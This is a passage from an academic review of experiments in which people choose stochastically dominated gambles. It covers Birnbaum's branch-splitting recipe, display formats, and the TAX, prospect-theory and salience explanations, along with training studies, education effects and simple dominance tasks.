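The three principles used earlier to derive dominance (coalescing, outcome monotonicity and transitivity) also require a preference for G+, because step 1 improves the root gamble and step 2 worsens it.

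The pair also tests Better Chances, although some violations of dominance are compatible with that principle. Suppose a person prefers the root gamble with a small prize of $14 rather than $12, and with a large prize of $96 rather than $90.

G+ is an even mixture of the root gamble and the version with the $14 prize. Since she prefers the $14 version, Better Chances requires her to prefer G+ to the root gamble. G− is also a mixture, with 17/18 of the root gamble and 1/18 of the version with the $90 prize. Since she prefers the root gamble to the $90 version, Better Chances requires her to prefer the root gamble to G−. If her preferences are transitive, she must prefer G+ to G−. Someone who really prefers G− must therefore give up Better Chances, transitivity or one of those two simple preferences. (Like Thornley's framework, this argument treats a mixture as the same lottery however someone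 displays it.)

### How often people choose the dominated gamble

In *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) gave 100 undergraduates four pairs of gambles built from the recipe, mixed in with more than a hundred other choices. Between G+ and G−, 73% chose the dominated gamble, and the average over the four pairs was 70%. Forty-one students chose the dominated gamble all four times, compared with about six expected if everyone had guessed. Nine students never chose it.

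The students also stated how much they would pay to get their preferred gamble instead of the other. On average, they would have paid $9.40 to get G− instead of G+. The payments were hypothetical, but they suggest that the students didn't regard the two gambles as nearly equal.

Inattention doesn't explain the results either. The same students answered 12 questions with transparent dominance, in which the gambles differed only in one prize or in the chance of a better prize. They chose the dominated gamble only 4% of the time. Birnbaum and Navarrete had excluded four people who chose it more than twice, but they found a similar rate of violations on questions made with the recipe in another group of 38 students, without excluding anyone.

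In a follow-up experiment, 31 undergraduates had a chance to play one of their chosen gambles for up to $220. They chose the dominated gamble 76% of the time. They also saw G+ and G− in canonical split form:

| Probability | G+ | G− |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $96 | $96 |
| 5% | $96 | $90 |
| 5% | $14 | $12 |
| 5% | $12 | $12 |

In the split form, 29 of the 31 students chose G+. Twenty-one of them chose G− in the combined form, and nobody switched in the opposite direction.

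This comparison helps identify which of the three principles fails. People nearly always respect outcome monotonicity when they can see the improved branch, as they can in the split form. But most violate coalescing, since they choose differently in the split and combined forms.

Transitivity fails less often. Birnbaum and Navarrete describe an experiment by Birnbaum, Patton and Lott in which 110 people also compared G+ and G− (and similar pairs) with their root gambles. In about a third of the cases where people chose G− over G+, they also chose G+ over the root gamble and the root gamble over G−, which completes a cycle and violates transitivity. In the other two-thirds, people also chose a dominated gamble in at least one comparison with the root. If they have the two simple preferences above, that choice violates Better Chances even without assuming transitivity.

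### Changing the display

Critics suggested many ways to make the dominance easier to see, such as using pie charts or numbers of tickets, which might help people add up the probabilities correctly. Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles*, tested 12 combinations of format and framing with 3,440 people. He told them that he would pick three people in each study to play one of their chosen gambles, with prizes of up to $110. Across the 12 conditions, people chose the dominated gamble 64.3% of the time in combined form and 12.2% in split form.

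Birnbaum's 2006 paper added three more formats. *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability* (Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom, 2008) added histograms and vertical lists. Johnson and Longbottom had designed these displays and were confident that they would reduce the violations. The table gives the results for G+ and G− in some of the formats. The first six rows come from the 2004 paper, the next two from the 2006 paper and the last two from the 2008 paper.

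| Display | People | Chose G− in combined form | Chose G− in split form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with decimal probabilities | 172 | 63% | 13% |
| Pie charts | 353 | 66% | 12% |
| Number of tickets for each prize | 342 | 71% | 6% |
| List of 20 tickets, one line per prize | 377 | 61% | 9% |
| The same list, at most ten tickets per line | 693 | 56% | 13% |
| Chance of winning each sum or more | 445 | 80% | 18% |
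| Ranges of ticket numbers | 141 | 84% | 8% |
| Table with matching tickets aligned | 141 | 72% | 9% |
| Histograms | 295 | 72% | 16% |
| Vertical lists of 20 tickets | 408 | 81% | 12% |

A majority chose the dominated gamble in every combined display, and a large majority chose the dominating gamble in every split display. This happened even with the lists, which show every ticket and so require no arithmetic. Crossing out the tickets that appear in both lists leaves $96 and $14 in G+ against $90 and $12 in G−. People evidently do this only when the layout puts the matching tickets on separate lines.

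Displaying cumulative chances increased violations, even though those are the numbers that define dominance. On average over two pairs, 83% of choices violated dominance in this format, compared with 62% in a control group that saw ordinary probabilities. One possible reason is that the second line shows a 95% chance of $14 or more in G+ and a 90% chance of $90 or more in G−, so a reader who compares the gambles line by line may prefer G−.

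Random slips can't explain why majorities violated dominance. In the cumulative format, 71% of people violated it on both pairs. Birnbaum's true and error model estimates that people slipped on 12% of these choices and that 92% would have violated dominance both times without slips. In the control group, the estimates are 23% and 72%. The model's "true" preferences include stable misreadings, so these figures don't show that people would stand by their choices after thinking them over.

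Birnbaum also separated the effect of splitting from the effect of colour that Tversky and Kahneman had proposed. He showed 157 undergraduates gambles in which matching branches had either the same marble colours or different ones, and presented each in combined and split form. The figures are the percentages of choices that violated dominance:

| | Combined | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours | 74.6% | 14.6% |
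| Different colours | 74.1% | 16.6% |

The colours made almost no difference. Colour could still have played some part in the original marble problem, because that problem had losing branches and these gambles did not. But the experiment shows that combining branches is enough to produce the violations.

The 2006 paper shows that the reversals also occur within individuals. Of 433 people, 310 chose G− in the combined form and G+ in the split form, and only 12 did the opposite. Since the same people saw the same odds both times, the change in display must have caused most of these reversals.

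The effect also extends to losses. Birnbaum asked 200 undergraduates to make similar choices twice, with hypothetical losses in place of the prizes, and they again picked the dominated gamble in more than 70% of the combined choices. People who answered more consistently made fewer slips but did not respect dominance more often. Their rate of true violations, as estimated by the model, was 85%, compared with 83% for the less consistent group.

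In another experiment, Birnbaum gave people an endowment and subtracted the same amount from every prize, so that some outcomes looked like losses. Each of the 92 participants faced 24 tests of dominance. Twelve participants violated it every time, and everyone violated it at least five times.

Education seems to make some difference. An earlier online study by Birnbaum aimed to recruit highly educated people, and 58% of its 1,224 participants chose G−, compared with 73% of the undergraduates he tested in a laboratory. On a similar pair the figures were 46% and 64%. (Whether training helps is a separate question, which comes up in the next section.)

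The incentives in these experiments were weak. Choosing G− instead of G+ costs 40 cents on average, and most participants had little chance of playing either gamble. But the mistake costs the same in split form, where nearly everyone avoids it. Low stakes might explain why people don't work harder on the combined version, but not why it needs so much more work than the split version. Birnbaum also cites an earlier study he did with Martin, in which undergraduates with a 1 in 15 chance of playing for prizes of up to $220 violated dominance about as often as those with no incentive.

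### The TAX model

Birnbaum designed the recipe using models in which splitting a branch changes its total weight. The most successful of these is the transfer of attention exchange model, or TAX. In TAX, the value of a gamble is a weighted average of the utilities on its branches, and the weights are calculated in two steps.

First, each branch gets a starting weight equal to its probability raised to the power 0.7. Splitting a branch therefore increases its total weight. A 10% branch has a starting weight of about 0.20, while two 5% branches have a combined starting weight of about 0.25.

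Second, some weight moves from branches with better prizes to branches with worse prizes. In a gamble with n branches, each branch transfers 1/(n + 1) of its starting weight to each branch with a worse prize. The transfer represents the extra attention that a cautious person gives to bad outcomes. Birnbaum took the power of 0.7 and the size of the transfer from earlier data, and set the utility of each prize equal to its dollar value.

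G+ has three branches, so each passes a quarter of its starting weight to every lower branch. The starting weights are 0.9289 for $96 and 0.1228 for each of the other prizes. After the transfers, the weights are:

- $96: 0.9289 − 0.2322 − 0.2322 = 0.4645
- $14: 0.1228 + 0.2322 − 0.0307 = 0.3243
- $12: 0.1228 + 0.2322 + 0.0307 = 0.3857

The value of G+ is the weighted average:

(0.4645 × 96 + 0.3243 × 14 + 0.3857 × 12) / 1.1745 ≈ 45.8.

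For G−, the starting weights are 0.8925, 0.1228 and 0.1995. The transfers give:

- $96: 0.8925 − 0.2231 − 0.2231 = 0.4463
- $90: 0.1228 + 0.2231 − 0.0307 = 0.3152
- $12: 0.1995 + 0.2231 + 0.0307 = 0.4533

Its value is

(0.4463 × 96 + 0.3152 × 90 + 0.4533 × 12) / 1.2148 ≈ 63.1.

The model therefore predicts that people will prefer G−. In G+, the two small prizes have a combined chance of only 10% but get about 60% of the weight, whereas in G−, the two large prizes get about 63%.

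Most of the difference comes from the splitting itself. In the model, the root gamble is worth 58.1. Splitting its $12 branch lowers this to 45.2 even if both halves still pay $12, and raising one half to $14 then adds less than a dollar. Splitting the $96 branch instead raises the value to 64.7, and lowering the small piece to $90 then reduces it by only about $1.60.

In canonical split form, both gambles have four branches with the same probabilities, and each branch passes a fifth of its starting weight to every lower branch. The weights are therefore the same for both gambles:

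| Probability | Weight | G+ | G− |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.3570 | $96 | $96 |
| 5% | 0.2522 | $96 | $90 |
| 5% | 0.3013 | $14 | $12 |
| 5% | 0.3504 | $12 | $12 |

Dividing by the total weight of 1.2609 gives values of about 53.1 for G+ and 51.4 for G−. G+ must have the higher value because it pays at least as much as G− on every branch and the weights are identical.

TAX also violates Better Chances for these gambles. Under TAX, the root gamble is worth 58.1 and the version with the $14 prize is worth 59.0, but their even mixture, G+, is worth 45.8, less than either. The version with the $90 prize is worth 54.8, but G−, which mixes that version with the root gamble, is worth 63.1, more than either.

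If people treat each line as a branch, the list with at most ten tickets per line splits the $96 prize in both gambles without fully matching their branches. TAX then values G+ at 63.9 and G− at 68.4, so people should still prefer the dominated gamble, but by a much smaller margin. Averaged over two pairs, violations in this format did fall to 53%, the lowest rate of the 12 conditions.

The sizes of the majorities fit TAX less well. In combined form, the TAX value of G− is more than $17 higher than that of G+, and about two-thirds of people choose G−. In split form, the value of G+ is less than $2 higher, and almost nine in ten choose G+. If people chose only by comparing TAX values, the larger difference should produce the larger majority. A natural explanation is that people first look for dominance, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, and estimate the value of each gamble only if they don't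 find it. TAX would then describe how people choose when they have missed the dominance.

### Why cumulative prospect theory can't explain the reversal

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman replaced their original theory with cumulative prospect theory, which is rank-dependent, like Buchak's. When all outcomes are gains, the weight of a prize is W(chance of at least that prize) − W(chance of more than that prize), where W is a function that rises from 0 to 1. In G+, the $96 prize has weight W(0.90). If someone splits its branch into 85% and 5%, the two pieces have a total weight of

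W(0.85) + [W(0.90) − W(0.85)] = W(0.90).

The same cancellation happens for every branch and every W, so the theory predicts the same choice in both forms, whatever W and utility function are used. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, G+ is worth $70.27 and G− is worth $69.73 in both forms.

Adding random slips to the theory doesn't make it fit the results, because slips alone can't produce a majority for G−. Birnbaum and Navarrete also compared TAX and cumulative prospect theory person by person, giving each the same number of adjustable parameters. TAX better predicted the choices of 81 of their 100 students.

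Without its merging step, original prospect theory allows splitting a branch to change a gamble's value. But its formula for gains adds up the weighted prizes without dividing by the total weight, so if splitting a branch raises that branch's weight, it must make the gamble better, even when the branch has the worst prize. In Birnbaum's recipe, however, splitting the $12 branch has to make the gamble worse.

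### The salience explanation

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2015), in *Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance as Salience Effects*, propose instead that people compare the gambles row by row and give too much weight to the row with the most eye-catching contrast. When the prizes are listed from best to worst, the rows for G+ and G− are $96 against $96, $14 against $90, and $12 against $12. Only the middle row differs, and it strongly favours G−.

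The model measures a person's resistance to such contrasts with a number δ between 0 and 1. A person with δ = 1 weights every row by its probability, and a lower δ means a greater distortion. In this example, the probabilities in the first and last rows count for only δ times as much as those in the middle row. After multiplying by δ and dividing by the total weight, the values are:

- G+: (0.05 × 14 + δ × 0.05 × 12 + δ × 0.90 × 96) / (0.05 + 0.95δ)
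- G−: (0.05 × 90 + δ × 0.10 × 12 + δ × 0.85 × 96) / (0.05 + 0.95δ)

G− has the higher value whenever δ is below 19/21, or about 0.90. Earlier research estimated an average δ of 0.7, so the model predicts that most people will choose G−.

It also predicts that splitting removes the violations. In canonical split form, no row favours G−, so extra attention to any row can only help G+. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster use a different split layout, in which one row has $96 against $12 and another $14 against $90. The first contrast is stronger and favours G+, so they again predict no violation.

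Both explanations therefore fit the main reversal, but they attribute it to different causes. TAX evaluates each gamble separately, while the salience model depends on which outcomes appear side by side. Some evidence favours TAX. Birnbaum and Navarrete report that people who priced these gambles one at a time also set higher prices for the dominated ones. To explain this, the salience model would need a further assumption about what people compare a gamble with when they see it alone.

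The result from the table with aligned tickets is also hard to explain by salience. In that format, the tickets that pay $90 in G− line up with tickets that pay $96 in G+, and the tickets that pay $14 in G+ line up with tickets that pay $12 in G−. Someone who compared the gambles position by position would find no advantage for G−, yet 72% chose it. The people who chose G− may have ignored the alignment and compared the second prize in each gamble, but then the layout matters less than the model suggests.

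The size of the preference doesn't show which model is right, because neither predicts it accurately. In the salience model with δ = 0.7, G− is worth only about $1.20 more than G+, but Birnbaum and Navarrete's students would have paid an average of $9.40 to have G− instead. The TAX model overestimates the difference, at more than $17.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster point to a variant in which G− pays $96 with probability 55%, $90 with probability 35% and $12 with probability 10%. Birnbaum found that 61% still preferred it to G+. Original prospect theory can't explain this choice, but the salience model can if δ is below 0.69. The estimated average is 0.7, so the model predicts a nearly even split. Under TAX, the dominated gamble is still worth about $17 more than G+.

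The salience model has the advantage of also applying to choices without risk, such as those between consumer products, which TAX doesn't cover. According to Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, it can explain why people favour gambles with more good branches in some cases where TAX can't.

### Beyond the recipe

Splitting also affects other well-known patterns of choice, most famously the Allais paradox, in which people's choices change when the experimenter alters an outcome that both gambles share. Birnbaum, Johnson and Longbottom tested a version with 20 tickets per gamble. The first choice was between 4 tickets paying $40 and 2 tickets paying $98, with all other tickets paying $2. In the second, 16 of the $2 tickets in each gamble paid $98 instead. Since both gambles change in the same way, expected utility theory requires the same choice each time. But 62% chose the riskier gamble in the first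 choice and only 11% in the second.

When the researchers split the branches to give the 16 shared tickets their own column, the figures were 45% and 55%, which reversed the usual pattern. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* reports a separate experiment in which splitting the outcomes eliminated the paradox.

Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider (2010), in *Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects*, checked whether random slips could explain such results. They gave 54 students at the University of Kiel 176 choices, repeated each question four times and paid each student according to one choice. After the researchers allowed for slips, splitting still changed preferences in 9 of 14 tests. The students violated transparent dominance only 1.6% of the time, so they were paying attention.

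The split form makes dominance easier to see, and Birnbaum and colleagues recommend it for helping people avoid dominated choices. But choices in split form don't necessarily reveal what people really want. The branches of the two gambles have to match, so how a gamble is split depends on the alternative. The same gamble may need three branches beside one alternative and five beside another. If splitting changes a gamble's value, then its value depends on the alternative, and preferences based on such displays could be circular. Some violations of expected utility also persisted in split form at Kiel, so better displays don't turn people into expected utility maximisers.

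The experiments don't show how often people meet such displays outside the laboratory, because Birnbaum built the gambles to produce violations. He also generated random pairs of three-branch gambles. One gamble dominated the other in about a third of the pairs, but TAX predicted a dominated choice in fewer than 2 cases per 10,000. If everyday choices resembled these random pairs, people who chose exactly as the model predicts would almost never violate dominance.

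People who sell risky products choose how to describe them. Birnbaum notes that a way of maximising violations could be used to make money. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster give the example of an insurer that lists several specific risks instead of one general risk. Customers may then pay a higher premium for the same cover.

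## Whether training helps and what violators believe

Most people avoid the dominated gamble once its branches are split, so teaching them to split the branches themselves might reduce violations. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tried this after a friendly disagreement. Some of them thought it should be easy to get people to notice dominance in Birnbaum's recipe, while Birnbaum suspected it might take a graduate-level course. They agreed that training would be impressive if it reduced the violation rate on a new pair of gambles to clearly below half, towards the rate for split gambles.

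### Teaching people to split branches

The first experiment recruited 1,309 people online. The researchers dropped duplicate addresses and the fastest and slowest 5% of responses in each group, which left 1,072. The choices were between lotteries of 20 or 25 tickets. One pair was G+ and G−, with prizes in pounds. The other pair followed the same recipe:

- F+: 23 tickets for £98, one for £8 and one for £4
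- F−: 22 tickets for £98, one for £92 and two for £4

Before training, 68% of those who saw the first pair chose G− and 71% of those who saw the second chose F−. In a separate group that saw G+ and G− in canonical split form, 18% chose the dominated gamble.

During training, people switched at least six times between the merged and split displays, while vertical lines appeared and faded to mark where the branches divided. The instructions were to compare the gambles ticket by ticket and find the one that always paid at least as much as the other. Everyone in the training groups then chose between G+ and G− in merged form. Half had trained on that pair and half on F+ and F−.

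Violations fell from 70% to 59%, with 166 people switching to the dominating gamble and 92 switching away from it. Among those who trained on the pair they were tested on, violations fell from 68% to 55%. Among those who trained on the other pair, they fell only from 71% to 63%, well short of the agreed standard.

During the training, 463 of the 687 trainees chose the dominating gamble. In their next choice, after the training ended, 240 of those 463 chose a dominated gamble. Failure to apply the lesson to new numbers can't fully explain this, because 110 of the 240 were choosing between the same two gambles as before.

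Participants who switched between the displays more than the required six times were less likely to commit violations afterwards, by about 1.8 percentage points per extra switch. More practice may have helped, or careful people may have both switched more and chosen better.

### Practice, indifference, commitment and slips

The second experiment, with 1,998 people, tested five explanations for the high rate of violations or the weak effect of training. The table gives the share of each group that chose G− over G+.

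| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No training, only a 20-second pause | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| Training | 69.7% | 59.2% |
| Training, plus a question about which gamble is likelier to do better | 77.2% | 61.3% |
| The same, plus the option to express indifference | 73.6% | 53.4% |
| Training before any choice | (no choice) | 55.5% |

Training lowered violations by about 11 points compared with the group that only paused, as in the first experiment. The group that only paused did not improve, so answering the same question twice can't explain the gain.

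Another possibility was that people stick with their first answer to seem consistent, even after training has shown them it was wrong. But people who trained before making any choice violated dominance only about 4 percentage points less often than those who had already chosen, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When people could say that they were indifferent instead of having to pick a gamble, only 17 of 401 did so before training and 6 afterwards, and violations remained common among the rest. Indifference therefore seems unlikely to explain most choices of G−.

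The same 401 people also compared G+ with a split version of itself, in which the 18 tickets for £96 appeared as 17 tickets and one ticket. The two versions are the same lottery, yet only 132 people were indifferent between them. Of the others, 214 preferred the split version and 55 the merged one. The TAX model predicts a preference for the split version because it gives that version a higher value. After training, 187 people were indifferent, still fewer than half.

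If training only confused people, they would make more slips and their answers would drift towards an even split. Violations would then seem to fall although nobody's real preference had changed. To check for this, the researchers presented the choices more than once and fitted the true and error model.

In the group without training, 95 of 402 people (24%) gave different answers to the two presentations of G+ and G−, which implies a slip rate of about 14%. Across both presentations, 66% of choices were violations, and correcting for slips at that rate gives a true rate of 72%. The same calculation for the trained group gives these results:

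| Pair | True violation rate without training | True violation rate with training | Slip rate without training | Slip rate with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ and G− | 72% | 63% | 14% | 16% |
| F+ and F− | 74% | 59% | 13% | 12% |

Training therefore changed stable choices by 10 to 15 points and hardly affected slips. The improvement on F+ and F− is encouraging because nobody in this experiment had trained on that pair. The estimates may understate how often people slipped, because only one other choice separated the two presentations. The researchers swapped the positions of the gambles, but some people may still have remembered and repeated their first answer.

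The limited success of training also bears on the idea that people look for dominance first and estimate values only if they miss it. If people could detect dominance only some of the time, they might notice that G+ beats the root gamble and that the root gamble beats G−, but miss that G+ beats G−. Their preferences would then form a cycle. Some of the cycles described above fit this pattern, but Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues report that Birnbaum and others later looked for it and found little evidence that more than a few people choose this way.

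### Which gamble violators think is likelier to do better

The fifth explanation was that people violate dominance knowingly. To test it, the researchers asked 395 people two questions about each pair, first which gamble they preferred and then "Which is more likely to yield a better outcome?" The answers before training were:

| | Said G− was likelier to do better | Said G+ was likelier to do better |
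|---|---|---|
| Preferred G− | 294 | 11 |
| Preferred G+ | 6 | 84 |

Of the 305 people who chose the dominated gamble, 96% also said it was more likely to turn out better. After training, 229 of the 242 remaining violators said the same. The group with the option of indifference could also answer that both gambles were equally likely to do better. In that group, 260 of 295 violators named the dominated gamble before training, and 13 named the dominant one.

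Before training, just 24 people across the two groups appeared to violate dominance knowingly, preferring G− while saying that G+ was more likely to do better. Only three of them gave the same pair of answers after training. Most of the others either switched to G+ or decided that G− had the better odds.

Most violators seem to accept something like the idea behind Better Chances but mistakenly think that G− has the better odds. The TAX model can explain this mistake if its weights work like felt probabilities. The two large prizes in G− would then appear to have a combined chance of about 63%, far higher than that of the single large prize in G+.

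People may instead choose G− for some other reason, such as liking a list with two big prizes, and then answer the question about the odds to match their choice. The order of the questions makes this easier, since everyone stated a preference before saying anything about the odds.

A different pair of gambles gives some idea of how far people separated the two questions. The "high-average" gamble had 4 tickets for £98, 8 for £40 and 8 for £32, and the "steady" gamble had 4 tickets for £58, 8 for £44 and 8 for £34. The high-average gamble paid £48.40 on average, against £42.80 for the steady gamble, but the steady gamble paid more on 16 of the 20 tickets when both sets were lined up in order of payout. Someone can therefore sensibly say that the steady gamble is more likely to do better and still prefer the high-average one.

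Many participants answered the likelihood question incorrectly. The share who correctly named the steady gamble fell from 51% before training to 39% afterwards in the group without the option of indifference, and from 38% to 30% in the group with it. The researchers say some participants may have judged overall value instead of likelihood. If so, their answers about G− partly repeat their preferences.

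However, people's answers about which gamble was likelier to do better did not always match their preferences. In the group with the option of indifference, 268 people preferred the high-average gamble before training, and 57 of them (21%) said that the steady gamble was likelier to do better. Only 4% of those who preferred G− said that G+ was likelier to do better. A cleaner test would examine beliefs about G+ and G− only among people who answered correctly about the steady gamble.

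The changes during training also fit misjudgment somewhat better. In the group that could not choose indifference, 96 people who had started by giving G− as both answers came to believe that G+ was likelier to do better, and 86 of them also came to prefer it. It seems more likely that the training corrected their beliefs and their preferences followed, because it was about which tickets pay what and gave people no new reason to care about higher prizes. But their preferences might have changed first and their stated beliefs followed.

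The comparison of G+ with its split version supports the same conclusion. Before training, 200 of 401 people said that the split version was more likely to give a better outcome, although both versions contain the same tickets. If they took the question literally, they were mistaken about the odds. If they were only reporting which version they liked, it is hard to see why they would have liked the split version except for a false impression that it paid better.

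### Being likelier to do better is not dominance

The question about a "better outcome" has a further difficulty, because a gamble can dominate another without being likelier to pay more. Suppose a single draw from three tickets settles two lotteries:

| Ticket | Dominated lottery | Dominating lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $10 |
| 2 | $30 | $20 |
| 3 | $10 | $31 |

The two lotteries have the same chance of paying at least $10 and the same chance of paying at least $20, but the dominating lottery can pay $31, while the other can pay at most $30. Yet the dominated lottery pays more on two tickets out of three. Such cases occur only when the draws are not independent. *Sklar's Theorem in an Imprecise Setting* (2016) notes that a dominating gamble is always at least as likely to do better than the other gamble as to do worse if the draws are independent, but not in general.

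This doesn't vindicate the people who thought G− was likelier to do better. With independent draws, G+ pays more than G− in 14% of cases. This happens when G+ pays £96 and G− pays less (0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5%) or when G+ pays £14 and G− pays £12 (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%). G− pays more in 9% of cases, when it pays £90 or £96 and G+ pays £14 or £12 (0.90 × 0.10). They tie in the other 77%.

A participant also could not have had in mind linked draws that favoured G−, because G− can never win on more tickets than G+, however anyone pairs them. Each gamble has 18 large prizes among its 20 tickets, so for every large prize in G− paired with a small one in G+, a £96 ticket in G+ must be paired with a £12 ticket in G−.

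A gamble can also be likelier to do better without dominating. The steady gamble is an example, since it offers no chance of £98. So a person who says that G+ is likelier to do better hasn't necessarily noticed that it dominates. She may think that G− makes up for its slightly worse odds by offering £90 where G+ offers only £14, just as the high-average gamble makes up for its worse odds by offering £98. Some of the 24 apparently knowing violators may have reasoned this way, and if so, they didn't knowingly reject dominance either.

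"Choose whatever is likelier to do better" is a poor substitute for either principle. It forbids preferring the high-average gamble, which both principles allow. It can also produce circular preferences. *Stochastic precedence and minima among dependent variables* (2019) points out that being likelier to do better is not in general a transitive relation. The belief question therefore supports only the conclusion that most violators are not knowingly turning down better odds. Whether they would accept Better Chances itself is a question for experiments that state a principle and let people revise their choices.

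### Education and violation rates

If violators misjudge the odds, people who know more about probability should violate dominance less often. Birnbaum (2000), in *Decision Making in the Lab and on the Web*, compared the 1,224 people in the online study mentioned above with a second online sample of 737. He recruited the first group partly by emailing two academic societies, one for decision research and one for mathematical psychology, and the second mainly through websites that list prize contests. The table gives the percentage of choices that violated dominance, averaged over two pairs.

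| Education | Women, first sample | Men, first sample | Women, second sample | Men, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 60% | 53% | 66% | 56% |
| Bachelor's degree | 62% | 43% | 57% | 56% |
| Some postgraduate study | 45% | 36% | 59% | 56% |
| Doctorate | 42% | 38% | 55% | 57% |

Violations fall with education in the first sample. In the second, they fall much less among women and not at all among men, though that sample included only 25 people with doctorates. Birnbaum notes that people in the first sample had more often studied decision making, so the subject studied may matter more than the number of years of education.

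The first sample included 95 specialists who had a doctorate and had read a scientific work on decision making, most of them members of the decision-making society. They also violated dominance, in 42% of their choices, and half of them chose G− over G+. The email had gone to people who, as Birnbaum puts it, would not want to be caught "behaving badly". Many of the specialists must have known the principle, so knowing it evidently doesn't ensure that someone notices when it applies.

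These are correlations among volunteers, so education itself may not lower the rate. People who stay in education longer may already have been better with numbers or more patient. The rate also depends on who volunteers. Undergraduates in the laboratory violated dominance more often than online participants of the same sex who also lacked a degree, and the difference from the first sample was about 10 points.

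A change in English law provides a better test of cause and effect, though with different choices. In 1972 England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for students born after 1 September 1957. *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* compares 2,700 people born within three years of that date, who made 25 choices about risk for real money. The reform increased education and affected incomes, but had no detectable effect on the quality of decisions. This is a reason not to attribute the pattern in the first online sample to schooling in general. Specialist training could still help, since an extra year of school at 15 is very different from graduate work in probability.

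## Violations in simple tasks and in insurance markets

Birnbaum designed his gambles to hide the dominance, so their 70% violation rate is a poor guide to how often people choose the worse option when the dominance isn't deliberately hidden. Most people choose the better option when it is easy to see. But some miss it even in very simple tasks, and at one large firm most employees chose a health insurance plan that was financially worse for them than another available plan.

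### Dominance in plain view

In the experiments described earlier, students chose a transparently dominated gamble only 4% of the time in one laboratory and 1.6% in another. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) reports higher rates among 220 undergraduates. The prize depended on the colour of a marble drawn from an urn, with red, white and blue equally likely. A table showed what each gamble paid for each colour, with one gamble directly above the other. In one question, the first gamble paid $10, $9 or $8 and the second paid $8 for every colour. Students could see that the first never paid less by comparing the gambles colour by colour, but 25% of the responses were for the second.

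The participants answered each question twice, so Birnbaum could estimate how many violations were slips. The last three columns of the table give the rates corrected for slips. The "safe" group is the 89 people who most often chose a sure sum in other questions, where neither option dominated.

| Dominating option | Dominated option | All responses | True rate, everyone | True rate, "safe" group | True rate, the other 131 |
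|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $9, $8 | $8, $8, $8 | 25% | 18% | 45% | 3% |
| $12, $12, $8 | $10, $10, $7 | 19% | 12% | 28% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $4, $4, $2 | 10% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| $8, $8, $8 | $5, $5, $2 | 9% | 4% | 6% | 2% |

Birnbaum suspects that the experiment encouraged these violations. In 24 of every 28 questions, participants chose between a safer gamble and a riskier one with a higher average payout, such as $10 for sure against equal chances of $27, $5 and $5. A cautious participant could identify the safer gamble by its narrower range of prizes, without comparing the gambles colour by colour. That shortcut leads to the wrong choice in the first two rows of the table and the right choice in the last two, where violations were much rarer. It doesn't explain why 12% of the cautious group preferred a gamble paying $4, $4 or $2 to a sure $8.

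Carelessness probably doesn't explain the high rates in the first two rows. Within the cautious group, people who gave more consistent answers violated dominance in those rows at least as often as the rest. In an earlier study by Birnbaum, 22 people each faced a dominance test 60 times. Two of them chose the dominated gamble every time, while answering 720 other questions with almost perfect consistency.

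A preference for certainty can't explain the violations in the second row, which offers no sure sum, though it might lead someone to knowingly give up a chance of an extra dollar or two for a sure $8. Birnbaum calls the violations intellectual mistakes and does not assume that people would keep making them if someone pointed them out.

Three of the four questions also test Better Chances. Suppose a person prefers more money to less. By betweenness, she prefers an even chance of $10 or $9 to a sure $9, and so, by transitivity, to a sure $8. The gamble in the first row gives her that even chance with probability 2/3 and $8 otherwise, so Better Chances requires her to prefer it to $8. In the last two rows, a mixture of $4 and $2 must be worse than $4, and a mixture of $5 and $2 must be worse than $5, so both must be worse than $8. The second row tests only dominance, because it compares a mixture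 of $12 and $8 with one of $10 and $7, and Better Chances does not rank mixtures of different pairs.

### The same prizes at different odds

In the simplest form of Better Chances, the prizes stay the same and only the odds differ. Charness, Karni and Levin (2007), in *Individual and Group Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people whether they would rather win $2 if a nine-sided die landed on 1 to 5, or win $2 if it landed on 1 to 6. They also hid these odds in a card game. Each round had two equally likely states, Up and Down, and participants drew cards from the left or right side of a screen:

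| State | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 black, 2 white | 6 black |
| Down | 2 black, 4 white | 6 white |

In the hardest version, every black card won a prize. Participants drew one card, put it back, and drew again from either side while the state stayed the same. Suppose the first card was a black one from the left. Black cards are twice as common on that side in state Up as in the other state, so the probability of Up rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second draw from the left wins with probability (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. A draw from the right wins whenever the state is Up, which has probability 6/9. The participant should therefore switch to the right, even though the left just won her a prize. After a white card from the left, she should stay there, because her chance of winning is 4/9 on the left and 3/9 on the right.

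Charness and colleagues then removed the difficulties one at a time. First they stopped paying for the first draw, so that nobody would feel lucky or unlucky about it. Then they told people that the probability of Up was 2/3. Finally, they used the die question to remove the last calculation.

Simplifying the task generally reduced violations, and Charness and colleagues infer that the violations came from errors of judgment rather than a preference for worse odds. The one exception was that people made more errors when they were told the probability of Up than when they had to work it out from a card. The researchers tentatively attribute this to a known bias in judging probabilities, but they want to see the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

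Pairs violated dominance less often than individuals, and groups of three less often still. We would expect this if anyone who sees the right answer can convince the others. Suppose half of people can work out the odds and the rest guess. Individuals will err 25% of the time. A pair will err only if neither member can work out the odds and their joint guess is wrong, which happens 12.5% of the time. For a group of three, the error rate falls to about 6%. A person who really preferred the worse odds would have less reason to give way, though she might do so to avoid an argument.

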